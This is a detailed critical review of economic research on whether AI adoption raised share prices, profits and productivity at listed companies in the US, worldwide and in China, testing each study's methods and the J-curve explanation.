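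If investors reward companies for talking about AI, companies have a reason to exaggerate. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) cites research that found short-term abnormal returns after companies packed their disclosures with AI keywords. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) reports that the number of companies on China's mainland exchanges that mention AI has surged since late 2022. Higher share prices could still be justified if the companies that talk most about AI also use it best, but a price rise can't show whether they do.

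### Did the gap last?

The gap between exposed and less exposed US companies persisted in the months after the release. In the 2023 version of the study, it exceeded 9% by 31 March 2023. The later version shows a second rise in early March, just before OpenAI released GPT-4. Neither version tracks the share portfolio beyond that spring.

Investors were still rewarding some companies for their links to AI three years later, though apparently different ones. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures how closely each company's share price moved with weekly growth in AI use, based on records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the fifth of US companies whose shares followed AI use most closely earned 0.60% a week more than the fifth that followed it least.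 That is more than 30% a year, which is too much to continue for long. The gap was 0.35–0.53% a week after the researchers allowed for the rise in technology, semiconductor or AI-themed shares, so a general technology rally explains only part of it. The gap was about 0.10% a week in other developed markets and indistinguishable from zero in emerging ones.

Borri and colleagues also traced these returns to occupations. Shares of companies with more analytical work, which had scored as highly exposed in 2022, now tended to follow AI use less closely, while shares of companies with more work that depends on communication and persuasion followed it more closely. Older exposure scores explained less than 2% of the differences between occupations. Investors may have changed their minds about who gains from AI, or the two methods may measure different things. Either way, the returns of 2024–2026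 can't confirm that the bets of December 2022 paid off.

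## Profit and productivity at US listed companies

Three studies have examined the performance of US companies using their accounts rather than share prices, which reflect investors' expectations. The first, of the S&P 500, found higher margins at the heaviest AI users. The second found higher productivity at companies that installed AI software before 2022. The third found that profit fell steeply at banks after ChatGPT's release.

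### Margins at S&P 500 companies

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, scored 510 companies each year from 2016 to 2025 on a scale of 1 (no evidence of AI use) to 5 (AI central to the business). Their regressions include a separate constant for each company and for each year, and they treat the results as correlations, not effects of AI. The scores cover all kinds of AI, and about a third of the company-years at score 5 come from before 2023.

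The table gives their estimates relative to a score of 1. Margins are in percentage points and the other rows in per cent.

| Outcome | Companies | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net margin | Technology | +2.8 | +2.7 | +4.3 | +5.0 |
| Net margin | Others | −1.7 | −2.7 | +2.4 | +12.6 |
| Tobin's q | Technology | +14 | +15 | +16 | +17 |
| Tobin's q | Others | −1 | −3 | −7 | −21 |
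| Employees | Technology | +8 | +11 | +28 | +44 |
| Employees | Others | −6 | −2 | −6 | +22 |
| Revenue per employee | Technology | −7 | −9 | −7 | −7 |
| Revenue per employee | Others | −4 | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Outside the technology sector, margins are 2.7 points lower at score 3, the pilot stage, and 12.6 points higher at score 5, which Yu and colleagues call deep integration. Both estimates are statistically significant. The researchers interpret them as a J-curve, in which companies first pay for data systems and reorganisation and save money later.

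A gain of 12.6 points from deep integration would more than double the profit of the median company in the data, which keeps 11% of its revenue as profit. The estimate rests on few companies. Apart from Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Tesla, only 24 companies outside the technology industries ever scored 5, for a total of 44 company-years.

One of the 24 is the vaccine maker Moderna. In 2019, when it scored 3, Moderna had revenue of about $60 million and lost about $514 million. Its net margin was −854%, the lowest in the data. In 2021, when it scored 5, it sold almost $18 billion of Covid-19 vaccine and its margin was 66%, the highest at that score. Its margin averaged about −64% over its four years at score 5, because vaccine sales later collapsed, and about −297% over its other four years.

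The difference is 233 points. Moderna accounts for 4 of the 44 company-years, so it adds about 21 points to a simple average (233 × 4 ÷ 44). The regression weights companies differently, which reduces Moderna's contribution to roughly 15 points, still more than the entire 12.6-point result. AI may have helped Moderna design its vaccine, but the pandemic determined how much of it governments bought. Yu and colleagues do not report the margin result without Moderna.

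Moderna also explains part of the dip at the pilot stage, because its three years at score 3 lower the average margin at that score by about 1.3 points. The median margin, which one company can hardly move, does not dip. It is 11% at scores 1 and 2, 12% at score 3, 13% at score 4 and 15% at score 5. When Yu and colleagues compare companies only with others in the same industry and year, the dip shrinks to 1.7 points and is no longer statistically significant.

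The gain for technology companies at score 5 falls from 5.0 to 2.6 points in the same comparison. Some of these companies probably earned more by selling products for AI than by using it. The chip makers Broadcom and Micron and the network-equipment maker Arista reached score 5 in 2024, when their customers were buying AI hardware for their data centres.

### Two companies and a fall in market value

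The two figures for Tobin's q quoted at the start, 47.8% higher and 23% lower, are both for companies outside technology at score 5. The first comes from a regression without company constants, so it compares different companies, while the second compares each company with its own past. Both are logarithmic estimates, equivalent to 61% higher and 21% lower in ordinary percentages. The simplest explanation for the reversal is that companies that were already highly valued were more likely to use AI, as Yu and colleagues suggest.

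The 21% fall is still odd, because investors who expected AI to pay off should have raised the price of these companies. Yu and colleagues traced much of it to two companies whose shares had dropped sharply since 2022. Align Technology, which makes clear dental braces, reached score 5 in 2024, while patients were cutting back on dental work they could postpone. The payroll-software company Paycom reached score 5 in 2025, after a new product had taken sales from its existing products and it had begun winning fewer new customers. Without these two, the fall is 12% and only weakly significant. After a further adjustment for industry and year, it is 3% and indistinguishable from zero.

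Removing companies that had bad luck for a known reason risks biasing the results unless the researcher also looks for companies that had good luck. In the margin regression, Moderna is the obvious one to check. So few companies score 5 that one or two can determine whether a result is positive or negative, so neither the gain in margins nor the fall in q outside technology is much evidence of AI's effect.

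Among technology companies, q is 14–17% higher at every score above 1. This premium disappears when companies are compared with others in the same industry and year, and the estimate at score 5 turns negative. Yu and colleagues conclude that investors rewarded the technology sector as a whole for AI, rather than the individual companies that used it most.

### More staff, but less revenue per employee

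Yu and colleagues report no meaningful gain in productivity, which they measure as revenue per employee. But outside technology, revenue per employee was about 4% lower at both the exploration stage (score 2) and the pilot stage (score 3) than at score 1, and both differences are highly significant. In 2025, almost two-thirds of companies outside technology and finance were at one of these two stages.

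Time lost to training could cause some of the shortfall, but AI subscriptions can't, because revenue per employee doesn't include costs. The estimates for staff numbers suggest that companies whose sales were growing slowly may also have been more inclined to try AI, perhaps in the hope of cutting costs. In logarithms, the change in revenue is the change in employees plus the change in revenue per employee. At the pilot stage, employees were down by about 2% and revenue per employee by 4%, so revenue was down by more than 6% relative to other companies. At the exploration stage, it was down by almost 10%. A few pilot projects could hardly reduce a large company's sales that much.

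Technology companies at score 5 had 44% more employees than those at score 1 but 7% less revenue per employee, which implies about a third more revenue. Their revenue was growing fast, and their headcount was growing faster. Yu and colleagues think it more likely that large companies adopt AI early than that AI makes companies hire, because large companies have more data and can spread the cost over more sales.

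These figures end in 2025, so they exclude the job cuts that followed. In the first quarter of 2026 Oracle cut about 30,000 jobs and Amazon 16,000, and most of the companies making such cuts cited AI as the main reason. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) also found in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* that executives of larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforce, while those of smaller companies expected modest growth.

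### Productivity after installing AI software, 2011–2021

The most favourable productivity result comes from Acharya and colleagues, who used data on AI installations at 2,600 listed US companies from 2011 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The installed products were mostly tools for building machine-learning systems, so the results describe companies that employed people to build such systems, not companies that gave their office staff an AI assistant.

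Adopters' total factor productivity, measured from value added, was 8.5% higher one year after adoption, 8.3% higher after two years and 9.7% higher after three, relative to non-adopters. Adopters did not significantly change their number of employees, their physical capital or their operating costs as a share of sales. They spent more on research, and their market value rose relative to their assets. Three years after adoption, they filed about 18% more patents per inventor and per dollar of research spending. Acharya and colleagues conclude that AI raised productivity by making research more effective rather than by cutting costs.

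The patent results were no stronger at high-tech companies or at companies with easy access to finance, and barely stronger at large ones. Companies with a single line of business gained more on several measures, such as the originality of their patents. Acharya and colleagues had expected the opposite, because diversified companies have more data to process. They suggest that a focused company's data are more consistent and therefore better for training a model.

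An 8.9% gain in productivity should be visible elsewhere in the accounts. The invented company from the section on performance measures has revenue of $10 million, value added of $7 million and operating costs of 80% of revenue. If it produced 8.9% more value added with the same staff at the same pay, its operating profit would rise by about $620,000. For that to happen, its costs would have to fall from 80% to about 74% of revenue, or its sales would have to grow by almost a third at the old cost ratio. Acharya and colleagues found no significant change in any cost ratio. Higher pay for research staff could absorb part of the gain, and the cost estimates may be too imprecise to detect the rest, but the two results are hard to reconcile.

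The timing also fits poorly with the research explanation. Most of the productivity gain had appeared after one year, but adopters' patent counts were significantly higher than non-adopters' only after two. Companies can use an idea before they patent it, but a new product or process usually takes time to affect sales.

Adopters may also have been moving to cloud computing in these years, and the pandemic then favoured companies that could sell and work online. Acharya and colleagues removed each industry's yearly average before estimating TFP, so the gain can't be explained by a boom across all retailers, though it could be explained by customers moving from traditional retailers to digital ones.

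The estimates also depend on choices in the calculation. In another version of the paper, probably earlier, Acharya and colleagues cover the same 2,600 companies and years but put the gain in TFP at 5.6% and the contribution to the productivity of the whole US economy at 1.51%. In the March 2026 version, the gain for each adopter is larger but the contribution to the economy is only 0.61%.

The second figure, 0.61%, combines the changes in productivity at adopters and non-adopters. Adopters account for 8.72% of US GDP, and their productivity rose by 0.085 in logarithms relative to non-adopters, which contributes 0.0074. Productivity at non-adopters fell by 0.007. Acharya and colleagues apply this decline to both groups, which together account for 18.6% of GDP, and so subtract 0.0013. The result is 0.0074 − 0.0013 = 0.0061. For the figure to be 1.51%, adopters would have to account for about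 27% of GDP, three times their actual share.

### Know-how as the source of the gain

According to Acharya and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Tania Babina, Fedyk and two others linked AI investment at US companies to growth and new products, with larger benefits at larger companies. Babina, He and Jiang (2026) found in *Canaries in the Gold Mine* that AI investment also raises productivity.

Babina and colleagues attribute the productivity gain to "organization capital", meaning lasting knowledge about how to run a particular company, which its staff acquire by doing the work. If an insurer's analysts spend two years teaching a model to sort claims, for example, the insurer gains both the model and staff who know which claims it gets wrong and how to route them. A competitor could buy similar software without getting that knowledge. They measure organization capital from workers' job descriptions,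 and find that the productivity gains come from the AI-skilled jobs that build it.

The figure quoted at the start, one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year from 2018 to 2024, adds up to about 7% over seven years. That is close to the 8.9% found by Acharya and colleagues, although one figure compares larger with smaller investments and the other compares adopters with non-adopters. The similarity gives some reassurance that companies that built their own AI systems became more productive than others. Both groups of researchers point to knowledge, rather than cheaper labour, as the reason.

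It is less clear that generative AI works in the same way. A company that buys a finished assistant needs fewer specialists and may gain less knowledge that its competitors lack. In the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, finance chiefs reported that AI had raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025 and expected a 3.0% gain in 2026, both well below 8.9%. The median company in that survey has 118 employees, so most are much smaller than those in the S&P 500.

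### A 428-point fall at banks

*The Innovation Tax* is the only one of the three studies designed around ChatGPT's release. Its initial sample is 809 US financial institutions from 2018 to 2025, and its two methods lead to opposite conclusions.

One study of banks uses two methods. The first is a regression that allows banks to affect one another. In it, return on equity was 0.42 percentage points higher at banks that mentioned AI in their filings, a small difference given the average of 10.8%. With the second method, synthetic difference-in-differences, the estimated effect is a fall of 4.28 percentage points in return on equity and 0.46 points in return on assets. The study interprets the first result as a sign that better banks adopt AI, and the second as the cost of introducing it.

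The second result is based on 10 adopters and 36 other banks, not on 809. The separate estimates by size are a fall of 1.29 points, based on 4 large adopters, and a fall of 5.17 points, based on 6 smaller ones. The terms that counted as adoption also include "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor", which banks were using long before ChatGPT.

The size of the fall is hard to believe. The median bank in the data has assets of $5.8 billion, so a fall of 0.46 percentage points in return on assets would cost it about $27 million a year after tax, or roughly 40% of its profit. By comparison, a bank that spent $5,000 a year on AI for each of 1,000 employees would pay $5 million before tax. The study lists graphics processors, data scientists and consultants as the main costs. A few of the largest banks spend heavily on these, but the estimated fall is four times as large at the smaller banks,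 which are more likely to rent their AI from a supplier.

In the study's quarter-by-quarter results, adopters' return on equity was already 3.1 points below that of the comparison group in the quarter before the banks first mentioned AI, and the gap had been widening. When the banks did mention AI, their return on equity rose by about 1.9 points and their return on assets by about 0.4 points, which does not fit a fall of 4.28 points. The study attributes the earlier decline to spending on preparations, but the same pattern would appear if banks with falling profits turned to AI.

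Rising interest rates and bank failures also affected banks. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, in the first quarter of what the study counts as the generative AI period. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic in May. Many other banks had to pay much more to keep their depositors, while still earning low fixed rates on older loans and bonds. At the end of 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charged larger banks about $16 billion to cover the cost of the failures.

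Higher interest rates hit banks with and without AI, so they can explain the result only if the ten adopters were more vulnerable than the comparison banks. With so few adopters, that could easily happen by chance. If three of them lost 14 points of return on equity because of their deposits and bonds, and the other seven lost nothing, the average would fall by 4.2 points even if AI had no effect. The study finds no effect when it moves the start date to early 2020, but that check can't detect a problem that began in 2022.

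### Where the three studies agree

In all three studies, adopters differed from other companies before adopting AI, and the result changes sign once the researchers account for this. Outside technology, companies at score 5 had higher market values than companies at score 1, but their values fell relative to their own past. Companies that installed AI software were less productive on average than companies that never did, but then narrowed the gap. Banks that mentioned AI had slightly higher returns, but the synthetic comparison showed a large fall.

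None of the three studies finds that companies quickly saved money by using AI. Operating costs did not fall significantly after companies installed AI software. Outside the technology sector, S&P 500 companies running pilot projects did not have higher margins, and the banks' profits fell in the study's main estimate. Staff numbers also didn't shrink much, at least up to 2025. The best-supported gains, reported by Acharya and colleagues and by Babina and colleagues, were at companies that employed specialists, and most of the years covered were before ChatGPT.

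## Listed companies worldwide before and after ChatGPT, and the productivity J-curve

When profits or productivity fall after companies adopt AI, as at US banks and at S&P 500 companies running pilot projects, researchers often explain the fall as the first half of a productivity J-curve. In a J-curve, measured productivity drops when a new technology arrives and later rises above its old level. Because this explanation treats a bad result as a sign of later gains, it should be tested against evidence that could prove it wrong. Rice and Guerrini's worldwide panel of listed companies runs from well before ChatGPT's release to three years after it, long enough to look for both halves of the curve.

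### Investment that looks like a cost

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) examines general purpose technologies, such as steam power and computers, which many industries can use and which keep improving. Companies gain little from them until they reorganise. Factory owners, for example, took about a generation to redesign their buildings around electric power. With AI, a company may first have to tidy its data, rewrite its procedures and train its staff. That work has lasting value, much like a new machine, but the company's accounts treat most of the wages paid for it as an ordinary expense for the year.

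This distorts measured productivity twice. In the early years productivity looks too low, because some of the staff are producing know-how that the company doesn't sell and the accounts don't count as output. In later years the know-how helps to produce sales but isn't counted as an input, so the same staff and machines appear to have become more productive.

In the invented example below, a company with constant staff and equipment produces 100 a year without AI. In year 1, some of the staff start building know-how. Each unit of know-how adds 0.2 to output in every following year, and a tenth of the know-how goes out of date each year.

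| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how at the start of the year | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Total output | 100 | 100 | 101 | 103 | 104 | 104 |
| Part of it that is new know-how | 0 | 5 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Output in the accounts | 100 | 95 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 102 | 102 |
| Measured productivity growth | | −5.0% | −4.7% | +6.6% | +5.7% | 0% |

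Measured productivity falls by 9.5% in two years and then rises by almost 13% in the next two, while true productivity stays the same. In year 2, for example, total output is 101, and the inputs, including the know-how, are also worth 101.

The company ends up selling 2 more a year than at the start, but it gave up 18 in sales over years 1 to 3. With interest at 10%, those lost sales come to 20 by the end of year 3, so the extra 2 a year is a 10% return. A J-curve can therefore come from an investment that only just pays for itself.

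Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula for the error in TFP growth. For one kind of investment it is roughly:

understatement of growth = hidden investment per dollar of visible investment × visible investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Suppose a company spends 0.5% of its output on AI software, and each dollar requires another four dollars of training and reorganisation. If its AI investment grows by 40% a year and its stock of AI capital by 20%, measured productivity growth is 0.4 percentage points too low (4 × 0.005 × (0.40 − 0.20)). Measured growth is too high if investment grows more slowly than the stock. There is no error when the two grow at the same rate, however much know-how the company has.

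Corporate research is an example of hidden assets that don't cause a J-curve. Each dollar of research capital at US listed companies is associated with roughly two to three dollars of market value, so investors seem to value assets missing from the books. But companies have invested in research at a steady pace for decades, so the resulting error in measured productivity growth is negligible. Software investment has grown much faster, and the error there is large. In the published version of the paper (2021), counting the hidden assets tied to computers and software raises US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. A revised working paper puts the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so official figures understated growth by about 0.3 points a year between those dates. The working paper describes the effects of AI as small but growing.

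These totals depend on how much hidden investment accompanies each dollar of visible investment. In the 2018 version, the researchers had no company data to estimate this for software, so they took a figure of about $10 from older work. That work had found $12 of market value per dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of $4. The method also assumes that investors value companies correctly.

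### A dip in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve in individual businesses, using Census Bureau surveys of listed and unlisted US manufacturers that covered AI use in 2017 and 2021. The AI was predictive, such as cameras that spot defects and software that forecasts sales. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026) reports that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants surveyed used any AI in 2021.

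The researchers combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use. Plants with an index one standard deviation higher had 1.3% lower TFP in 2021, after adjusting for size, management practices, other digital tools and other factors. In a separate comparison, the researchers followed about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017 and assumed that none used AI at the start. Value added fell by 1.9% for each standard deviation of AI use, with staff and equipment held constant.

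McElheran and colleagues expect selection to hide losses, because better plants usually adopt new technology first. But in their data, plants that were less productive in 2019 were, if anything, slightly heavier users of AI in 2021. Selection could therefore also exaggerate losses, and could account for part of a gap as small as 1.3%.

McElheran and colleagues also use an instrumental variable, which gives a loss of 44%. The survey asked plant managers what prevented or delayed their use of AI. About 12% named a lack of expertise, 43% cost and 28% the absence of a use for it. The instrument is whether a manager named a lack of expertise, on the theory that plants without that shortage find AI easier to adopt. McElheran and colleagues stress that the estimate applies only to plants whose decision depended on expertise, about 3% of the total.

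Even for those plants the figure is doubtful. Managers who did not name expertise ran plants with about 6% lower value added per worker, but their AI use was only 0.08 standard deviations higher. The method attributes the whole productivity gap to that small difference in AI use, so it multiplies the gap, and any bias in it, by twelve. The managers who named expertise may have run better plants that had already looked seriously at AI. As a check, the researchers examined two groups of plants in which the instrument did not predict AI use. They found no significant productivity gap, but the standard errors are about 3%, too large to rule out a gap of 6%.

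McElheran and colleagues think that factories really did produce less, because AI disrupted methods that had worked. In the invented example, by contrast, the company lost nothing and better accounting would have removed the dip. They find that plants using more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Plants at least 25 years old also dropped established practices, such as reviewing production figures with shop-floor staff. The researchers calculate that this could explain about half of those plants' productivity loss. All of these results use the same instrument, so they share its weakness.

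When firms are compared with their own past, which is the more reliable comparison, the estimated effect of AI also depends on age. It is positive for firms younger than about 13 years and negative for older ones, which have more routines to disrupt.

To test for the recovery that the J-curve predicts, McElheran and colleagues followed the same firms from 2017 to 2021. Each standard deviation of AI use in 2017 was associated with 0.8% more employment growth over the four years, 0.5% more revenue growth and 0.3% more growth in revenue per worker. The productivity gain is less than a fifth of the 1.9% loss in the earlier period. The estimate covers only firms that survived until 2021, and the researchers warn that selection may have inflated it. The data show productivity falling and then starting to recover, but not rising above its old level.

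### Slower growth at 1,296 adopters

Rice and Guerrini ask the same question about 13,331 listed companies around the world. Their measure covers all kinds of AI, and no company met its two-quarter rule before the third quarter of 2015. The June 2026 version of the study follows 1,296 adopters for up to 12 quarters after the quarter of adoption, along with the same number of matched companies that never described using AI.

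The table gives the differences between adopters and their matched companies, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The first three rows are annual growth rates. The last two columns come from separate regressions on the quarters before and after ChatGPT's release.

| Outcome | All years | Before the fourth quarter of 2022 | From the fourth quarter of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.95 (0.29) | −0.34 (0.42) | −0.69 (0.30) |
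| Revenue | −1.14 (0.47) | −1.75 (0.70) | +0.73 (0.84) |
| Revenue per employee | −0.17 (0.44) | −1.44 (0.64) | +1.59 (0.87) |
| EBITDA margin | +0.63 (0.99) | −0.43 (1.26) | +2.17 (1.17) |
| Debt as a share of assets | +0.69 (0.43) | +0.03 (0.63) | +0.02 (0.32) |

Over all years, adopters' workforces grew about one percentage point a year more slowly. For example, a company with 1,000 employees that would have grown by 4% a year would have 1,094 after three years instead of 1,125. The gap appeared within a year of adoption and was still there after three years.

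Revenue growth slowed by about as much as employment growth, so revenue per employee grew at almost the same rate as at the matched companies. The 95% range for the difference is about −1.0 to +0.7 percentage points a year, which rules out a large productivity gain but not one of half a point a year.

The employment result is similar in other versions of the analysis. Matching each adopter with five companies instead of one hardly changes it. Rice and Guerrini also run a version that counts only sentences their classifier labelled with a confidence of at least 90. In their simpler regression, the decline in employment growth then nearly doubles, from 1.4 to 2.7 points, and the decline in revenue growth rises from 2.0 to 4.0. They conclude that misclassified companies dilute the main estimates. That is plausible, but only 633 pairs remain, and companies that describe their AI most explicitly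 may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to labelling accuracy.

The revenue result is less stable. The March 2026 draft counted a company as an adopter after a single quarter and left out those that adopted before 2020. It found employment growth 1.1 points lower, revenue growth only 0.2 points lower and no significant change in revenue per employee. The decline in revenue apparently comes largely from the earliest adopters, which fits the middle column of the table.

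### Is the change after 2022 real?

Before ChatGPT's release, adopters' revenue per employee grew 1.4 points a year more slowly than that of the matched companies. Afterwards it grew 1.6 points faster, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Rice and Guerrini interpret the slower growth as the early phase of a J-curve, and the faster growth as a sign that generative AI is replacing labour and the upswing is beginning.

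The 3.0-point swing in revenue per employee is probably more than chance, since its standard error is about 1.1 if the two estimates are independent. The evidence for a change in employment growth is much weaker. Employment growth was 0.3 points lower at adopters before ChatGPT's release and 0.7 points lower after it. Only the second figure is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 0.35 points with a standard error of about 0.5, so the data don't show that AI began to replace workers only after 2022.

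Slower hiring also accounts for about 0.7 of the 1.6 points. The rest comes from faster revenue growth, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The two estimates come from different companies. A company that adopted in 2017 contributes only to the earlier one, and a company that adopted in 2024 can contribute its results after adoption only to the later one. Rice and Guerrini argue that their approach is still cleaner than splitting companies by adoption date, because all 1,296 pairs appear in both regressions. But the later regression uses only quarters from the end of 2022 onwards, so a company that adopted in early 2020 has no quarter before adoption to compare its later results with. The later estimates must therefore come mostly from companies that adopted in 2023 or afterwards, which the data cover for less than three years after adoption.

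The weighting also explains why the table shows a larger decline in employment growth over all years, 0.95 points, than in either period. Rice and Guerrini say that each regression weights the groups of adopters differently, so readers should compare the two periods with each other and not with the overall figure.

They also test for gaps that existed before adoption. In the later period, they find a significant gap in EBITDA margin (p = 0.03), so its gain of 2.2 points may have begun before the companies adopted AI. They find no significant gap in revenue per employee (p = 0.095). These p-values appear to be the lowest of five, one for each earlier quarter. Even with no earlier gaps, the lowest p-value from five independent tests would fall below 0.03 about one time in seven, and below 0.095 about two times in five. The margin result is therefore a mild warning, and the result for revenue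 per employee is only mildly reassuring.

Other changes after 2022 are a bigger worry. Interest rates rose, technology companies cut jobs after the pandemic hiring boom, and companies in many industries looked for savings. Matching within broad sectors removes what affected a whole sector equally, but leaves some differences between companies. Adopters still had slightly less debt than their matched companies, which would have helped them when borrowing became expensive.

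The companies that Rice and Guerrini used for comparison also became more unusual over time. By the end of 2025, about 75% of technology companies were describing their use of AI in a given quarter. A technology company that had never done so by then may have been in trouble or in a declining business. If so, part of the adopters' better revenue after 2022 reflects the weakness of the comparison companies.

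Some adopters may also have gained revenue by selling AI. The measure counts AI in a company's products as well as AI that its own staff use. By the end of 2025, managers described both kinds in 46% of the quarters with evidence of AI use, and only internal uses in about 20%. Higher sales of AI products would raise revenue per employee even if employees worked no faster.

Rice and Guerrini argue that the growth of internal uses fits the idea that AI is replacing labour, but their March draft gives this little support. Employment growth fell by 0.9 points at companies that described only internal uses and by 1.3 points at those that described only AI products. The difference is too small to be reliable, but if AI were replacing office staff, employment growth should have fallen more at the companies with only internal uses.

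### Adoption as part of a restructuring

A company that plans to cut costs may announce AI at the same time, either because AI makes the cuts possible or because it is a more attractive explanation for them. In that case, its employment would have slowed even without AI. In their March draft, Rice and Guerrini suggest that companies with falling demand may have turned to AI in response, as part of a cost-cutting programme.

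The restructuring explanation fits the period after ChatGPT's release better than the period before it. Before the release, adopters' revenue growth slowed but their hiring hardly changed, whereas a restructuring company would normally cut staff. After the release, adopters' hiring slowed while their revenue held steady, a pattern that both cost-cutting and successful automation would produce.

To separate the two, researchers could compare adopters with companies that announced a restructuring in the same quarter without mentioning AI. If employment and revenue per employee moved similarly in both groups, AI would probably not be the cause. They could also check when the restructuring began. A hiring freeze that starts a year before anyone in the company uses an AI tool can't be an effect of the tool, unless managers froze hiring because they expected it.

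### J-curve, plain cost or better technology

Even if AI caused the changes in both periods, three explanations remain. The early decline could reflect investment that pays off later, or money and effort that companies never recover. Alternatively, the AI of the 2010s may have been a poor investment for many companies and generative AI a better one. Each would produce a different pattern across companies that adopted at different times.

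| Explanation | Companies that adopted in 2017 | Companies that adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| J-curve | Productivity dips, then recovers after some years | The same dip, seven years later |
| Plain cost | Productivity dips and doesn't recover | The same dip, with no recovery |
| Better technology | Productivity dips, and improves only if they switch to the new tools | Little or no dip, with gains soon after adoption |

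In a J-curve, the recovery depends on how long ago a company adopted AI, whereas a recovery caused by a change of technology depends on the date. Splitting the data at the end of 2022 mixes the two, because companies in the later period differ from the earlier ones both in the tools they adopted and in how long they had used them.

The estimates for the later period come mostly from recent adopters, which should be in the dip of a J-curve. Instead, their revenue per employee grew faster than that of the matched companies. If that gain is real, it supports the third explanation more than an upswing of the J-curve. The dip could plausibly be shallower for generative AI, since employees can use a chatbot without the company first building its own system.

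A more direct test would group the companies that adopted between 2015 and 2019 by year of adoption and follow each group for at least six years. The panel already covers those years for companies that remain listed, but Rice and Guerrini's estimates stop at 12 quarters. A recovery five years after adoption in every group would suggest a J-curve, while one that began in 2023 in every group would suggest better technology or some other event that year. If no group recovered, adoption would have hurt performance with no later gain. The test needs a deadline set in advance, because supporters of the J-curve could always ask for more time by pointing out that electrification took a generation.

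Researchers could also measure the hidden investment itself, using records of how staff spent their time. The median adopter in the panel has about 1,900 employees. A loss of 1.4 points a year adds up to more than 4% after three years, the output of about 80 people. A company that builds its own AI systems might have that many people working on data, training and new procedures, but it seems a lot for one that runs a few projects. If the missing output did not go into know-how, the companies either suffered a real disruption, like the one that McElheran and colleagues describe, or were falling behind for reasons unrelated to AI.

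Share prices offer another test of the J-curve. If a company is building valuable know-how rather than just incurring a cost, its market value should rise relative to its book assets (its Tobin's q) while its measured productivity falls. In the S&P 500 study, however, companies outside the technology sector that were at the pilot stage had revenue per employee about 4% lower and a Tobin's q about 3% lower than those without AI. This is weak evidence against a J-curve, because a few companies strongly affect the estimates. A higher q wouldn't settle the question either, because investors may pay for a story about AI as readily as for know-how.

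Managers' own accounts are no substitute for these tests. IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* reports that 95% of the sentences linking AI with productivity, nearly all of them about the future, described productivity as rising. Managers would make such claims whether they were at the bottom of a J-curve or their AI projects were never going to pay off.

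## Productivity at Chinese listed companies

Most studies of Chinese listed companies find that productivity rises once a company uses AI, in one case by about 11%, and few report an early dip. But almost all of the data come from before Chinese companies could buy generative AI, and several of the published figures change a lot when recalculated.

### Why China supplies so many studies

More than 5,000 companies list shares, known as "A-shares", on mainland China's exchanges. They all end their financial year on 31 December and publish annual reports by the end of April, following an outline set by the securities regulator. Data providers such as CSMAR and Wind sell the accounts in a format that researchers can use directly in regressions. CSMAR also sells counts of digital-technology terms in the annual reports, so researchers can get measures of both technology and performance from one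 supplier.

China's Communist Party has made steady growth in TFP a core goal for 2026–2030, according to *数据安全监管与企业全要素生产率* (Ma and Zhan, 2026), a study of the country's data-security law.

Most of the studies follow much the same recipe:

1. Count the AI terms in each annual report, add one and take the logarithm.
2. Estimate each company's TFP, often with the Levinsohn–Petrin method.
3. Regress TFP on the AI measure, with a constant for each company and year and about ten control variables.
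4. Repeat the regression with other measures, matched companies and an instrument.
5. Show that AI also raises something else, such as innovation, and present that as the mechanism.
6. Split the sample, for example into state-owned and private companies.

The logarithm in the first step gives a lot of weight to a company's first few mentions of AI. Going from no mentions to one registers as the same change as going from 9 to 19, because the count plus one doubles in both cases.

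In an early example, *Influence of artificial intelligence applications on total factor productivity of enterprises* (2024), Zhong, Xu and Zhang measured AI use from the text of annual reports. They found that AI raised total factor productivity, mainly through innovation and by replacing low-skilled workers. They also found that large and profitable companies were more likely to use AI, a selection problem that the later steps of the method are supposed to solve.

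### An 11% gain from adoption

Jian and colleagues used 68,903 company-years from 2011 to 2023. They gave each company an AI score between 0 and 1, which combined its share of AI jobs, AI-related investment, AI patents and the language of its reports. A company became an adopter in the first year its score reached 0.5. With company and year fixed effects and eight controls, the coefficient on AI was 0.1036, which means 10.9% higher total factor productivity for a company that moves from 0 to 1.

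That is a very large gain. If the invented company, with revenue of $10 million, produced 10.9% more with the same staff, equipment and materials, its EBITDA would rise by more than half, from $2 million to $3.1 million.

The sample averages 5,300 companies a year, but mainland China had only about 2,300 listed companies in 2011 and didn't have 5,300 until 2023. The paper doesn't explain where the extra observations come from. The AI score is supposed to measure how intensively a company uses AI, but it has a mean of 0.3643 and a standard deviation of 0.4812. That is the largest standard deviation possible for a variable between 0 and 1 with that mean, and it occurs only if every value is exactly 0 or 1. The regression therefore compares adopters with non-adopters and can't show whether heavier use brings larger gains.

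The check for earlier trends has a more serious problem. The table shows the estimated gap in log productivity between adopters and other companies in the years around adoption.

| Years from adoption | −4 | −3 | −2 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.162 | 0.115 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.101 | 0.076 | 0.088 |
| Standard error | 0.239 | 0.165 | 0.169 | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

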